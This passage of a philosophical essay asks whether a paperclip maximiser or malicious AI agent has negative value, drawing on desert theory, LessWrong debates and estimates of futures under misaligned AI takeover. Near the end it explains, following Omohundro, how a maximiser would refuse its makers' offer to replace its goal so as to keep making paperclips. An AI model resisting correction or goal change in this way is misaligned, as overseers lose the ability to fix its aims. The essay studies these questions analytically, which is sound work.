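Shelly Kagan's *The Geometry of Desert* (2012) works out such ideas with graphs. The horizontal axis shows how well off somebody is, and the vertical axis shows how good this is from the standpoint of desert. Each person's graph looks like a mountain, with its peak at the level of welfare the person deserves. Kagan thinks the slopes depend on character, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*. If someone deserves to suffer, the right-hand slope is steeper, so it is worse from the standpoint of desert if they are 10 units too happy than if they are 10 units too miserable. The reverse is true for someone who deserves to be happy.

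Suppose a malicious agent deserves a welfare of −10. Desert value peaks at 0 there, and falls by 2 for each unit of welfare above −10 and by 1 for each unit below. Kagan's graphs leave out the ordinary value of welfare, so the last column adds it back.

| Agent's welfare | Value from the standpoint of desert | Value with welfare added |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | −20 | −50 |
| −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 0 | −20 | −20 |
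| 10 | −40 | −30 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

With these invented numbers, the agent makes the world worse at every level of welfare. It does the least damage when it suffers exactly as much as it deserves, and each unit of welfare above that point makes the world worse by 1. The agent is as bad for the world when it is very happy, at 30, as when it is in torment, at −30.

Feit and Kershnar defend a similarly shaped curve, but on theirs each extra unit of undeserved happiness does less damage than the one before. They conclude that people who deserve to suffer can't add value to the world. In their view, even deserved suffering is bad, just less bad than the alternatives. They also think that deserved suffering doesn't have to come from punishment. If a criminal escapes punishment but suffers just as much in a car crash, they consider that as good in itself as a proper sentence.

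The peak allows a theory to count the agent's happiness as bad without implying that more torment is always better. A simpler theory would multiply the welfare someone gets by the welfare they deserve. An agent that deserved −10 and enjoyed 30 would then contribute −300. But if it suffered at −1,000, it would contribute 10,000, and more suffering would always add more value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Desert* gives this as essentially Kagan's reason for rejecting the multiplying view.

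### Deserving less happiness or deserving to suffer

"The wicked don't deserve to be happy" might mean that they deserve less happiness than other people, or that they deserve to suffer. Kagan calls the level of welfare a person deserves their "peak". A bad agent's peak is lower than other people's but still above zero on the first reading, and below zero on the second. Which reading is correct largely determines whether a bad agent's happy life can make the world worse.

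The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desert offers a simple formula for what someone contributes, which is their welfare minus the distance between that and the welfare they deserve. If an agent deserves 10 and gets 30, the distance is 20, so it contributes 30 − 20 = 10. If it deserves −10 and gets 30, the distance is 40, so it contributes 30 − 40 = −10. Under this formula, anyone who gets more than they deserve contributes exactly what they deserve, so such an agent has negative value only if it deserves to suffer.

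But the formula doesn't quite imply that the agent's *happiness* makes the world worse. The agent that deserves −10 contributes −10 when it is ecstatic, and also when it suffers exactly as it should. To get the result that its happiness does damage, we have to count undeserved welfare more heavily. Let *w* be the agent's welfare, *d* the welfare it deserves, and *s* the amount that each undeserved unit subtracts. When *w* is greater than *d*, the agent contributes

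*w* − *s*(*w* − *d*).

The value of *s* is 1 in the encyclopedia's formula and 2 in the curve for the malicious agent. The table shows the results for an agent with a welfare of 30.

| Welfare the agent deserves | *s* = ½ | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| 0 | 15 | 0 | −30 |
| −10 | 10 | −10 | −50 |

If *s* is a half, even an agent that deserves to suffer can improve the world by being happy enough. If *s* is 2, even an agent that deserves some happiness can have negative value if it gets too much. This could let people condemn a bad agent's happiness without claiming that anyone deserves to suffer. But if *s* is 2 for everybody, a good person who deserves 20 and by luck gets 50 contributes −10, and hardly anyone would think that her luck gave her negative value. Kagan's varying slopes would avoid this by making *s* large for bad agents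 and small for good ones. Whether a bad agent had negative value would then depend on how large we made *s*, and it is hard to see what could justify one number over another.

### Pleasure that counts only if its owner is good

Another view is that happiness has value only if the person who has it is good. Kant's remarks suggest something like this, and Ross similarly described pleasure as good when it is neither undeserved nor the product of a bad disposition. On this view, the malicious agent's pleasure in music has no value, but it doesn't make the world worse.

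So on the conditional view alone, the contented maximiser's happiness has zero value. The maximiser would be no better than an unfeeling one with the same goal, and no worse. To conclude that its happiness makes things worse, we have to add that the combination of vice and happiness is bad. Hurka's *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014) treats desert claims as claims about such combinations. On this account, virtue and pleasure together have extra value, as do vice and pain together, which Moore's principle of organic unities allows.

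This leaves two options, similar to Hurka's and Hiller's accounts of malicious pleasure. A vicious agent's happiness might still be good as pleasure but be outweighed by the badness of the mismatch, or vice might remove its value, so that only the mismatch counts.

Hurka's reason to prefer the first view comes from the case of deserved pain. If a criminal's vice turned his pain into something purely good, we ought to be simply delighted by his punishment. A better response is sombre, combining gladness that justice is being done with sorrow that somebody is in pain. That response makes sense only if the pain is still bad as pain. By analogy, a wicked person's pleasure would still be good as pleasure, but bad overall because it is undeserved. Hurka recognises that one can reject the analogy. Someone could feel a pang at a murderer's pain but nothing at his pleasure, and would then have to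 treat the two cases differently.

### Does desert require responsibility?

All these calculations start from what the agent deserves, but Kagan's graphs don't show how to determine that. According to a review of *The Geometry of Desert* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kagan sets aside whether desert depends on free will and what makes people deserving. The answers to those questions determine what an artificial agent deserves if its makers gave it its goals and it has never wronged anyone.

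The simplest argument that an agent with very bad goals can deserve to suffer is that desert depends on character. Hurka's theory of moral desert is that the virtuous deserve pleasure and the vicious deserve to suffer. If malice alone is enough to make someone vicious, it shouldn't matter where the malice came from or whether they have ever harmed anyone.

People can also deserve things without being responsible for what makes them deserving. In Feldman's example, diners who fall ill because a restaurant served them spoiled food deserve compensation, although they did nothing to cause the illness. Likewise, a sick child deserves its parents' care. These examples refute the general principle that we must be responsible for whatever makes us deserving. But they all involve deserving help or redress, and none shows that anyone can deserve to suffer for something they couldn't help. Joel Feinberg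 pointed out that even things that aren't persons can be deserving. The encyclopedia mentions that the scene of a massacre may deserve demolition, which is a harsher kind of desert, but a building has no welfare to lose.

Feit and Kershnar take a middle position. They limit moral desert to morally responsible agents, so a spitting cobra may deserve its fearsome reputation but can't morally deserve to suffer. However, they leave open whether an agent must be responsible for the particular feature that makes it deserving. They require the agent to be autonomous, which means it has a coherent set of desires, including desires about its own desires, and can guide its actions by them. It must also be free of "alien influences", which come from outside its normal thinking and would move it to revise its desires if it knew about them.

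The paperclip maximiser does surprisingly well on this test. It wants paperclips and wants to keep wanting them. If it found out that a programmer's mistake had given it this goal, it wouldn't change its desires, so the mistake doesn't count as an alien influence. The same resistance to change that makes the maximiser dangerous would also make it autonomous. But Feit and Kershnar add that to exercise autonomy, an agent must adopt its desires through its own reasoning. The maximiser didn't do this, because it started out wanting paperclips.

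An example with a person makes the result harder to accept. Suppose somebody secretly rewires a kind woman's brain overnight, and she wakes up wanting others to suffer and wanting to stay that way. When she learns what happened, she is glad. Under the test's condition about alien influences, her malice is now her own. Yet most of us would pity her, and few would think that her next pleasant meal made the world worse. Unlike her, an artificial agent had no earlier self for anyone to wrong. That removes one reason for pity, but it isn't a reason to think the agent deserves pain.

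The agent's clean record also counts in its favour. Feit and Kershnar imagine two equally vicious criminals. One orders a murder by telephone, while the other would love to do the same but holds back because he suspects the FBI is listening. Feit and Kershnar think the first deserves a punishment that the second doesn't. An agent that has never harmed anyone is like the second criminal, so it deserves at most what its character alone can justify. We also can't appeal to the harm it would do later. Many philosophers accept that nobody can deserve something now because of a feature they will have only in the future, which is why it seems wrong to punish people before they commit their crimes.

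The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests handling such cases by giving everyone a moral baseline that they don't have to earn, much as we presume people innocent until proven guilty. On this view, only desert can justify departing from the baseline. If an agent has done nothing blameworthy, nothing justifies treating its welfare as worth less than anyone else's, however unpleasant its goals.

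The case for negative desert is therefore strongest for a malicious agent that has reflected on its malice, endorsed it and acted on it. It is weak for the contented maximiser in its sealed station, which has harmed nobody and bears nobody any ill will. If the maximiser deserves neither happiness nor suffering, its happiness has a value of zero under the simple formula. Feit and Kershnar, by contrast, think it is good when someone who deserves nothing in particular is happy, although each extra unit of happiness adds a little less value.

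## Would a universe containing only such an agent be better or worse than an empty one?

The simplest way to judge whether an agent makes the world worse is to compare a universe containing only that agent with an empty one. In *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, the user DataPacRat offered readers two options. In the first, all life in the solar system, and presumably in the universe, dies except for a paperclip-making mind. In the second, that mind dies too. Everyone else dies in both cases, so their deaths give no reason to prefer either option.

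DataPacRat also asked anyone who would keep the maximiser whether they would still prefer it to a single bacterium, a thriving population of trilobites, or a population of australopithecines, the early relatives of humans. One reader put the limit somewhere between the trilobites and the australopithecines.

### Why readers disagreed

One reader would prefer the maximiser to an empty universe because people invented paperclips, so it would be a sort of memorial to humanity that might last until the heat death of the universe. Another wanted some descendant of humanity to solve hard and interesting problems in physics and logistics, as the maximiser would have to. A third, who gave weight to several theories of welfare, noted that the maximiser could do fairly well on many of them, since it could learn, grow and satisfy its desires. Apart from its effects on other life, this reader thought,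 its existence would be better than nothing, though far short of the best use of the same resources.

Most of the readers who preferred the empty universe worried that the maximiser might prevent life from arising again, or turn beautiful rock formations into paperclips.

One reader objected to the maximiser's life itself, finding an AI obsessed with paperclips about as repugnant as a cow that wants to be eaten. The maximiser might think its life worth living, but the reader judged a life by whether they would enjoy living it themselves, with only those changes to their mind that they would accept. Someone replied that this was like refusing to buy your friends vanilla ice cream because you prefer chocolate. The reader compared it instead to refusing to buy cocaine for a friend who asks for it.

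The cocaine example shows that it can be bad for people to get what they want. But we think so largely because cocaine would ruin other things the friend wants, such as good health. Paperclips don't ruin anything else the maximiser wants, so if it enjoys its work, the ice cream comparison seems closer.

Even if one maximiser is worth slightly more than nothing, it doesn't follow that enough maximisers are worth more than a small number of humans. That follows only if their value keeps adding up without limit. We could instead hold that it approaches a ceiling, as Pumo does for human cells in separate boxes, or that human flourishing always takes priority. Another reader was tempted to choose the empty universe to avoid the conclusion about large numbers, but that isn't a good reason to deny that a single maximiser has any value.

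Some readers were indifferent. One said they would flip a coin, because they would be dead either way. Someone else remarked that this reader would presumably never give their life to save the world, and the reader replied that in that case other people would survive to care about the result. Another reader had a better reason for indifference, since they cared only about beings with feelings and assumed that the maximiser had none.

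| Verdict on the maximiser | Reason | What the reason concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Better than nothing | It achieves difficult things | The agent |
| Better than nothing | It satisfies its desires | The agent |
| Better than nothing | It is a memorial to humanity | Its connection with people |
| Worse than nothing | Its life isn't worth living | The agent |
| Worse than nothing | It destroys beautiful things | Its effects |
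| Worse than nothing | It prevents new life | Its effects |
| No different from nothing | It has no feelings | The agent |
| No different from nothing | The person choosing won't see the result | The person choosing |

### The same choice without the effects

The agent's effects can easily decide the answer. One reader considered the same paperclip maximiser in three cases and changed their answer twice. If life might arise again, the reader chose the empty universe, because the maximiser would probably stop it. If life could never again arise naturally, the reader chose the maximiser, because it might make a mistake and produce something worthwhile. If life could never arise in any way, the reader chose the empty universe again, to save the interesting things in it from becoming paperclips.

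Readers also argued about how likely such mistakes were. One expected the maximiser to spread across space and give its distant parts some independence, so that over a very long time some of them might drift towards other goals and even become persons. Others replied that computers can keep checking stored data for errors indefinitely using few resources, and that a maximiser has strong reason to protect its goal. These replies are probably right about a competent maximiser, but the dispute only concerns what the agent might turn into.

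To judge the agent alone, suppose a universe contains only one paperclip-making mind and a large lump of dull metal. The mind came about by chance, so it has killed nobody and doesn't commemorate anyone. It never creates other minds, no life could arise whether or not it exists, and it can't influence anything outside its universe. The metal is no more beautiful than a heap of paperclips. The alternative is a universe with the same metal but no mind.

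This removes every reason in the table that concerns effects. It also removes the memorial, which was never quite a reason to keep the *mind*, since objects such as paperclips would commemorate us too. It is also doubtful that an unseen memorial is worth much. In one variant from the discussion, there are two barren planets, one of which has replicas of all the earth's museums and libraries buried where nobody will ever find them. A reader preferred the planet with the replicas but wouldn't have paid five dollars for the difference.

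With nobody else in the universe, only the agent's welfare, achievements and attitudes can make it better or worse than an empty one. If only felt welfare counts, a universe containing an unfeeling maximiser is exactly as good as an empty one, and a universe containing a contented maximiser is better. If unmet desires have negative value, a universe containing a maximiser that wants far more metal than exists could be worse than an empty one, as the calculation with 100 regions showed.

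On Hurka's account of vice, the contented maximiser in the moon station had a value of −60, mostly because it ignored the townspeople. In the restated case, there are no other people for it to ignore, so even if the disproportion in its attitudes still subtracts 20, its pleasure of 60 leaves it with a value of 40. Someone who accepts this version of Hurka's account could therefore prefer a universe containing only the maximiser to an empty one and still think that our own universe would be better without it.

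A malicious agent doesn't benefit from isolation in the same way, because it can imagine victims. It is then like the deluded sadist, whose universe Smart preferred to an empty one. Moore's view of cruelty supports preferring the empty universe.

### Almost nothing or less than nothing

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky predicted that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system with detailed and reliable inheritance from human morality shapes it. This is slightly different from the view often attributed to him, that a future full of paperclips would be terrible.

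He would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures and projects he couldn't understand at all. But he thought such a galaxy would exist only if somebody's goals favoured it, and that most possible goals don't.

Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts, and that losing just one of them can ruin the rest. A mind with almost all our values but no boredom might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discovery, might spend eternity believing that it had just made a breakthrough. An unfeeling mind might make real discoveries that nobody ever enjoyed. None of these minds would correct the omission, because each would judge its goals by those same goals. He also thought that boredom, at least in its human form, is an accident of our evolution. An efficient maximiser would explore only as much as was useful and then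 repeat the best option it had found.

He called the resulting future dull and pointless, and said you wouldn't mourn its loss. If it had negative value, you would be glad to lose it.

A simple model shows why the absence of something valuable can reduce a future's value to zero but not below it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) suggests treating a future's value as the product of many factors. Suppose there are ten factors, each between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.8 on all of them has a value of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, while one that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the other has a value of 0. If we took the average instead, these futures would score 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplication makes value fragile, but it can't produce a negative total unless some factor can be negative. The illustration of Pumo's theory had such a factor, alignment, which ran from −1 to 1. In Yudkowsky's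 examples, by contrast, something valuable is absent.

Much therefore depends on whether value is a product of separate goods. Yudkowsky himself said only some losses would destroy nearly all value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a future in which almost everyone lives the same life, perfected for individual happiness. This future loses almost all its value if diversity matters a great deal, but is still very good if diversity is only one good among many.

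Yudkowsky's view comes close to indifference between an empty universe and one containing only the unfeeling maximiser. He wrote that a universe with "no one to bear witness to it might as well not be", though he wasn't sure that an unfeeling mind could make real discoveries. The contented maximiser is harder to dismiss because it enjoys its universe. Its days may be extremely repetitive, but a hedonist will say the millionth identical pleasure is worth as much as the first. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about boredom will think the millionth adds almost nothing, but neither of them has a reason to call it bad.

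### What would make the total negative

Suffering is the most plausible reason a maximiser's universe would be worse than an empty one. The maximiser could cause suffering without wanting to. It might need millions of workers, and if minds that feel pain took the fewest resources to build, it would have no reason to build minds that don't. It might also simulate people or animals in enough detail for them to suffer. But pain may be a crude way to guide behaviour, and workers who can foresee the results of their actions may not need it.

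How much suffering this would take depends on how we weigh it against happiness. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, mentions draft work in which he estimates that, given our moral uncertainty, suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. Let *H* be the amount of happiness in a future, *S* the amount of suffering and *k* the extra weight on suffering. The total is then

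*H* − *kS*,

which is negative whenever *S* is greater than *H*/*k*. With a weight of 4, suffering has to exceed a quarter of the happiness, and with a weight of 10, only a tenth.

Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and a maximiser's almost worthless future contains 1 unit of happiness.

| Suffering | Total if *k* = 4 | Total if *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 |
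| 0.5 | −1 | −4 |

All these totals are close to zero on a scale of 100, but half of them are negative. So even if Yudkowsky is right that the future will contain almost nothing of worth, it could still be worse than an empty universe. When there is very little happiness, a small amount of suffering can make the total negative, and if the unfeeling maximiser creates no happiness, any suffering will.

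The amount of suffering might not be small, though. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked people who work on AI alignment whether a misaligned AI would create a world that "rounds to zero" by their values. One respondent saw no strong reason to expect extreme disvalue, arguing that accidental suffering is probably far less intense, per unit of computing power, than the best experiences someone could create on purpose. Another's best guess was that a universe controlled by a misaligned AI would have negative value, partly because they gave some weight to ethical views that focus on suffering. A third refused to add up the total because they didn't think joy could cancel suffering.

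On some moral theories, the total can be negative with less suffering, or with none. On a critical-level view in population ethics, a life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive level. If that level is 10 and a maximiser creates a million workers with a welfare of 4, each counts as 4 − 10 = −6, so together they contribute −6 million, even though each is glad to be alive. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future of happy but very short lives could have negative value on such a view. One of DataPacRat's readers mentioned a more extreme view, the philosopher David Benatar's asymmetry between pleasure and pain. Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. On his view, the absence of pleasure in an empty universe is not bad, so a universe containing only a maximiser that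 ever suffers is worse than an empty one.

If the maximiser creates separate workers and they suffer, it has instrumental disvalue, just as it would if it poisoned a town. Their suffering has no bearing on the restated case, which contains no other minds. But it may be hard to say where the maximiser ends and its workers begin. If parts of its mind suffer while the whole is content, we have to decide whether those parts are victims or whether the maximiser's life is going worse than it seems.

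### Could unaligned minds be worth as much as we are?

The paperclip maximiser is an extreme example, and a universe containing other AIs that don't share our goals might be much better. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote an influential essay in 2018 on when such an AI would be morally valuable, which *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* later analysed. Christiano distinguished being a moral patient from having preferences that it would be good to satisfy. The contented maximiser may be a moral patient, but hardly anyone thinks it is good for the universe to fill up with paperclips. An unfeeling machine that wanted people to flourish would not be a moral patient, but it would be good to satisfy its preferences.

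Christiano thought that an AI's preferences mattered more than its experiences for the long-run future. This makes sense for a powerful AI, because its own experiences might be a tiny part of what happens in a galaxy, while its preferences would shape almost everything else. It makes less sense for an agent that is alone and never creates anyone, because that agent's experiences are the only ones and its preferences affect only inanimate matter.

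Christiano also doubted that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they chose to do. People who feel that way tend to compare AIs with children, but he thought it was just as accurate to compare them with corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through space and pursue some strange goal descended from profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be valuable.

His example of a possibly good successor was a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation of the earth. Once it was nearly as mature as ours, we would show it the real world and give it control. Nobody would have designed its members to want what we want, so they would be unaligned in the sense AI researchers use. A commenter objected that we would accept them only because we expected their values to resemble ours. If so, they would be aligned in the moral sense, and the example wouldn't show that badly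 misaligned minds can be good successors.

Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, goes further and calls it largely arbitrary, from an impartial point of view, to privilege human values over AI values. In 2024 he argued that total utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible whoever has it, have no clear reason to prefer a future run by humans, or by AIs that share human preferences, to one run by unaligned AIs, which would also have preferences and satisfy many of them. He didn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch was much worthier in itself than an AI's desire for a paperclip, though he thought satisfying either could give someone a good experience.

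Barnett's conclusion depends on whether unaligned AIs would be conscious, and he thought they probably would. Octopuses seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor with us was extremely primitive, so consciousness may arise fairly easily in sophisticated minds. He also expected AIs that learn from human writing to pick up many human moral concepts. And he doubted that humans would do much to fill the universe with happy beings, because few people are total utilitarians, and when people create other conscious beings in large numbers, they often do so for food. He therefore thought that, for a total utilitarian, the value of aligning AI with human preferences was unclear and could be about zero. He still thought alignment was clearly valuable for the people alive today.

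Critics replied that Barnett was wrong about what kinds of beings the future would contain. He mostly discussed a society of AIs and people who work and consume, and whose happiness is largely a by-product. One critic expected nearly all the value to come from beings that someone creates specifically because their lives would be so good. A few people who cared about this could produce more value than everyone else. Suppose that 99 percent of computing power goes to ordinary purposes and produces 99 units of value, while the remaining 1 percent goes to creating the best possible lives and produces 1,000 units. On this view, we should ask which future would contain more people who make that effort, and the critic thought that humans who had reflected carefully were more likely to make it.

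Barnett answered that happiness is worth just as much when someone pursues it selfishly, so an AI giving itself an extremely good experience is as valuable as it giving the same experience to another AI. He is right about the value of each experience, but the critic could still say that selfish agents will create fewer good experiences. One person who answered Neyman was more pessimistic than either and expected an unaligned future to contain few minds of any kind.

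Another critic used a simple model to explain why anyone should expect to lose by replacing human values. Imagine a million possible moral outlooks. Humanity has 1,000 of them, including yours, and divides its resources equally, so your outlook gets a thousandth. An unaligned AI has *N* outlooks, drawn at random from the same million. The chance that yours is among them is *N*/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets 1/*N* of the resources. Your expected share is therefore

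(*N*/1,000,000) × (1/*N*) = 1/1,000,000,

however many outlooks the AI has. By your standards, the human future is a thousand times better.

Barnett replied that new generations of humans change their values too, and that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. He also thought that many kinds of minds could arrive at the aim of creating many good experiences because it is simple, so it wasn't like one random outlook in a million. The critic doubted this, because humans seem to become utilitarians partly through feeling pleasure, pain and empathy. The model is therefore more convincing about values that depend on the details of human life than about values that any conscious mind might share.

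Barnett's argument adds to the welfarist case for the contented maximiser without changing it. Total utilitarianism implies that a civilisation of happy paperclip makers would be good, and that a single one would be slightly good. The critics mostly disputed how much such minds would be worth compared with the alternatives, and didn't need to claim that they would be worse than nothing.

### Estimates of a future under misaligned AI

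A few people have tried to quantify the comparison. The respondent to Neyman who saw no strong reason to expect extreme disvalue guessed that, compared with a future under the respondent's own control, one under human control would lose about a third of the value and one under misaligned AIs would be worth more like a ninth, but called these figures "incredibly unconfident". In a separate online argument, someone sympathetic to unaligned AIs estimated that a future run by them would have 15 percent of the value of one with aligned AIs, if both kinds arrived immediately. The opponent estimated 10 to 30 percent, and suspected that the two had mostly been talking past each other.

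MacAskill instead groups takeover by misaligned AI with human extinction as a "roughly zero-value" outcome. He uses the grouping to compare two ways to improve the future. He thinks humanity has a better than 80 percent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe this century, but that even then the future will probably be less than 10 percent as good as it could be. With figures of exactly 80 and 10 percent, removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible in every case where humanity avoids catastrophe would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much.

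The result changes if a misaligned AI's future isn't worth zero. Suppose for simplicity that AI takeover is the only catastrophe and that the future after it is worth *v*, as a fraction of the best feasible future. Removing the risk is then worth 0.2 × (0.1 − *v*).

| Value of a future under misaligned AI | Gain from removing the risk |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1% |
| 0 | 2% |
| −0.1 | 4% |
| −1 | 22% |

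A slightly negative future hardly affects MacAskill's comparison, but a terrible one would greatly strengthen the case for preventing takeover. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that the essays leave out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because he and MacAskill consider them very unlikely or unimportant. MacAskill does expect people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones.

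An essay from Forethought, which published MacAskill's series, considers AIs that try to do good but whose idea of the good may seem alien to us. It argues that giving them control could be desirable even if the result was far from perfect, because the future is likely to be highly suboptimal anyway. That argument doesn't extend to a paperclip maximiser, which isn't trying to do good.

These percentages are hard to compare because they use different standards for 100 percent. The respondent's one-ninth is a share of what their own values would achieve, while MacAskill's 10 percent is a share of the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. A future worth only 10 percent of that best one might still be wonderful by present standards.

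The zero point also varies. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future's value by comparing it with gambles between the best futures and human extinction. A future worth 10 percent of the best feasible one is as good as a 10 percent chance of the best and a 90 percent chance of near-term extinction. A future has negative value on this scale if certain extinction would be better. But human extinction wouldn't leave the universe empty if aliens exist or could evolve later.

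The respondent told Neyman that misaligned AI was probably somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilisation from the earth, because aliens might otherwise use the same resources better, but that it was considerably better than nobody ever making much use of those resources. As an invented example, suppose the AI's future is worth 5 and the aliens it would displace would have produced 8. The AI is then worth −3 compared with human extinction and 5 compared with an empty universe.

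The AI alone may be worth even less than 5. The respondent guessed that half the value of AI control would come from acausal trade, in which distant civilisations that can't communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would do. On that guess, the AI would be worth 2.5 in a universe with nobody to trade with.

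## Does the disvalue belong to the goal, to what protects it, or to the whole agent?

An agent can make the world worse even if most of the agent is good. Pumo ranks the paperclip maximiser below a rock, but doesn't think its whole mind has negative value. Pumo says the badness is in one part of the maximiser's value function, and that it would be ideal to cut out that part and save the rest of the vast mind. Several philosophers who write about evil people hold instead that someone with bad enough aims is bad as a whole person.

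### The parts of a maximiser

According to Pumo, the bad parts of a paperclip maximiser are the drive to maximise the number of paperclips at all costs, whatever stabilises and protects that drive, and whatever lets the drive control the rest of the mind. The rest of the mind includes everything the maximiser knows and can do, such as its knowledge of physics and its skill at planning. Pumo doesn't see wanting paperclips as the problem.

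It is easy to see why the wish is harmless on its own. Suppose a librarian collects paperclips for their own sake, but her drawer holds only 500 and she has no interest in owning more. She also cares about other people. If *P* is the number of paperclips and *L* is the number of people alive, we might describe her goals by the score

min(*P*, 500) + 1,000*L*.

Paperclips can add at most 500 points, and each life adds 1,000, so she would never let anyone die for her collection. The maximiser's score is just *P*.

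This suggests that "at all costs" doesn't name a separate part of the maximiser. The trouble is that *L* is missing, not that the maximiser wants paperclips too intensely, since multiplying its score by a thousand wouldn't change any of its choices. A ceiling on the number of paperclips wouldn't make up for the lack of *L*. An agent that wanted 500 paperclips and nothing else could always use another planet's worth of guards and computers to become slightly more certain that it had 500.

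Pumo's idea of cutting out the bad part therefore suits some minds better than others. Pumo's model is addiction, which the rest of a mind can sometimes get rid of without much damage, and other parts of the mind then use the same neurons. This is possible because an addict also wants other things, such as health and the company of friends. If we deleted *P* from the maximiser's score, the score would be empty. The mind would still know an enormous amount, but it would have no reason to do one thing instead of another. To get any good out of it, we would also have to give it a new goal.

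Whether the goal's control over the rest of the mind is bad depends on what it controls. Pumo thinks the central wrong of slavery is that it turns someone who could act independently into an extension of somebody else. If one person controlled the minds of millions, the millions would still work out the details of their own actions, but that person would set all their goals. Pumo would object to this even if they were perfectly happy. A maximiser whose mind contained many potential agents, each capable of its own projects, would resemble that tyrant. But Pumo doesn't object to your control over your arm, which could do almost nothing without you. The part of a maximiser that forecasts the weather or designs factories is probably more like an arm than a slave.

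Control can also serve a good goal. When a frightened parent runs into a burning house because concern for their child overrides everything else, we admire the parent for it.

### How an agent comes to protect its goal

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions (the rules they use to score outcomes) from modification.

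To see why, suppose the makers of a paperclip maximiser offer to replace its goal with the goal of baking cakes. It expects to make a million paperclips if it refuses, but only a thousand if it accepts, all of them before the change. As in Bostrom's story, it judges both futures by the goal it has now, so it refuses. It protects its goal for the same reason it would mend a broken paperclip machine, which is that doing so leads to more paperclips. It needn't be fond of the goal or afraid of change.

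Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that means-end rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper restated their argument with an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants the wall to be blue. So she seems to pursue the goal for as long as she has it.

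The critic answered that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and her choice will prevent it. This seems right if her goal is for the wall to end up blue. One of the paper's authors replied that an agent could take its current goal into account and still regard the goal's failure as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has that goal. The author also found it plausible that AIs would protect their goals for other reasons, and said the paper disputed only the argument from instrumental rationality.

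The dispute depends on which goal an agent uses to judge the future. Let *V*₀ be its current goal, *V*ₜ its goal at a later time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at that time. One kind of agent maximises the sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) over all future times, so it judges every moment by its current goal. Another maximises the sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), so it judges each moment by the goal it will have then. Suppose either agent could switch to wanting cakes, or to wanting grains of sand to exist, and that each paperclip, cake or grain is worth one point.

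| Option | Score by the current goal | Score by the goal it will have |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Switch to cakes | 1,000 | 900,000 |
| Switch to grains of sand | 1,000 | More than a billion billion |

An agent that uses the first column keeps its goal, while one that uses the second immediately replaces it with a goal that the world already satisfies. Another participant in the discussion found the second result quite strange.

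The standard maximiser uses the first column. Its tendency to protect its goal follows from judging the future by the number of paperclips and being able to foresee how a change of goal would affect that number, so no one could remove the tendency while leaving everything else alone. A maximiser might also build separate protections, such as backup copies of its goal, and an engineer could at least in principle remove those.

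### Is the protection itself bad?

The same protection could guard a good goal. Suppose that a goal adds *v* units of value to the world each year, and that a protective system makes it last for *T*₁ years instead of *T*₀. The system's instrumental value is then

*v*(*T*₁ − *T*₀).

Suppose a goal does 10 units of harm a year, and a system that protects it makes it last 50 years instead of 5. The 45 extra years give the system a value of −450. If the same system protected a goal that did 10 units of good a year, its value would be 450. The system therefore seems to have no value of its own, like a lock that could be on a medicine cabinet or a torture chamber.

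Pumo could reply that protecting any goal from change rules out some options, so it is slightly bad whatever the goal is. For example, a kind ruler who could never change their mind couldn't correct a mistake about what is good for people. If we count this loss as 1 unit, the totals become −451 and 449. This adjustment seems sensible, but it doesn't explain why protecting a paperclip goal should be especially bad in itself.

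A protective attitude is different from a protective mechanism. A sadist might treasure his own malice and avoid kind people in case they soften him. On Hurka's account of vice, malice is evil and it is evil to love an evil for itself, so the sadist's devotion to his malice is a further vice. By the same reasoning, someone who values her own kindness and takes care not to lose it has a further virtue. But the maximiser doesn't treasure its goal. It would give the goal up if that led to more paperclips, so it has no further vice of this kind.

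Some philosophers treat resistance to change as part of what makes a person evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013) describes their "fixity thesis", which holds that evil people have such durable characters that they hardly ever reform. This fits the feeling that an evil person is close to a moral write-off. Todd Calder objects with the example of Darlene and Geoff, who are both disposed to do evil. Darlene's disposition is highly fixed, while Geoff's isn't, but only because he is capricious and doesn't care whether he has it. It is hard to believe that Darlene is evil and Geoff is not. If Calder is right, fixity makes an evil character last longer but doesn't make it evil.

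*Irredeemable Evildoers as Post-Persons* (2026) argues that, on certain accounts of personhood, some evildoers who are beyond redemption no longer count as persons. Even if this were true, it would concern what others owe such people, not how good or bad their existence makes the world.

### Evil as a defect in something good

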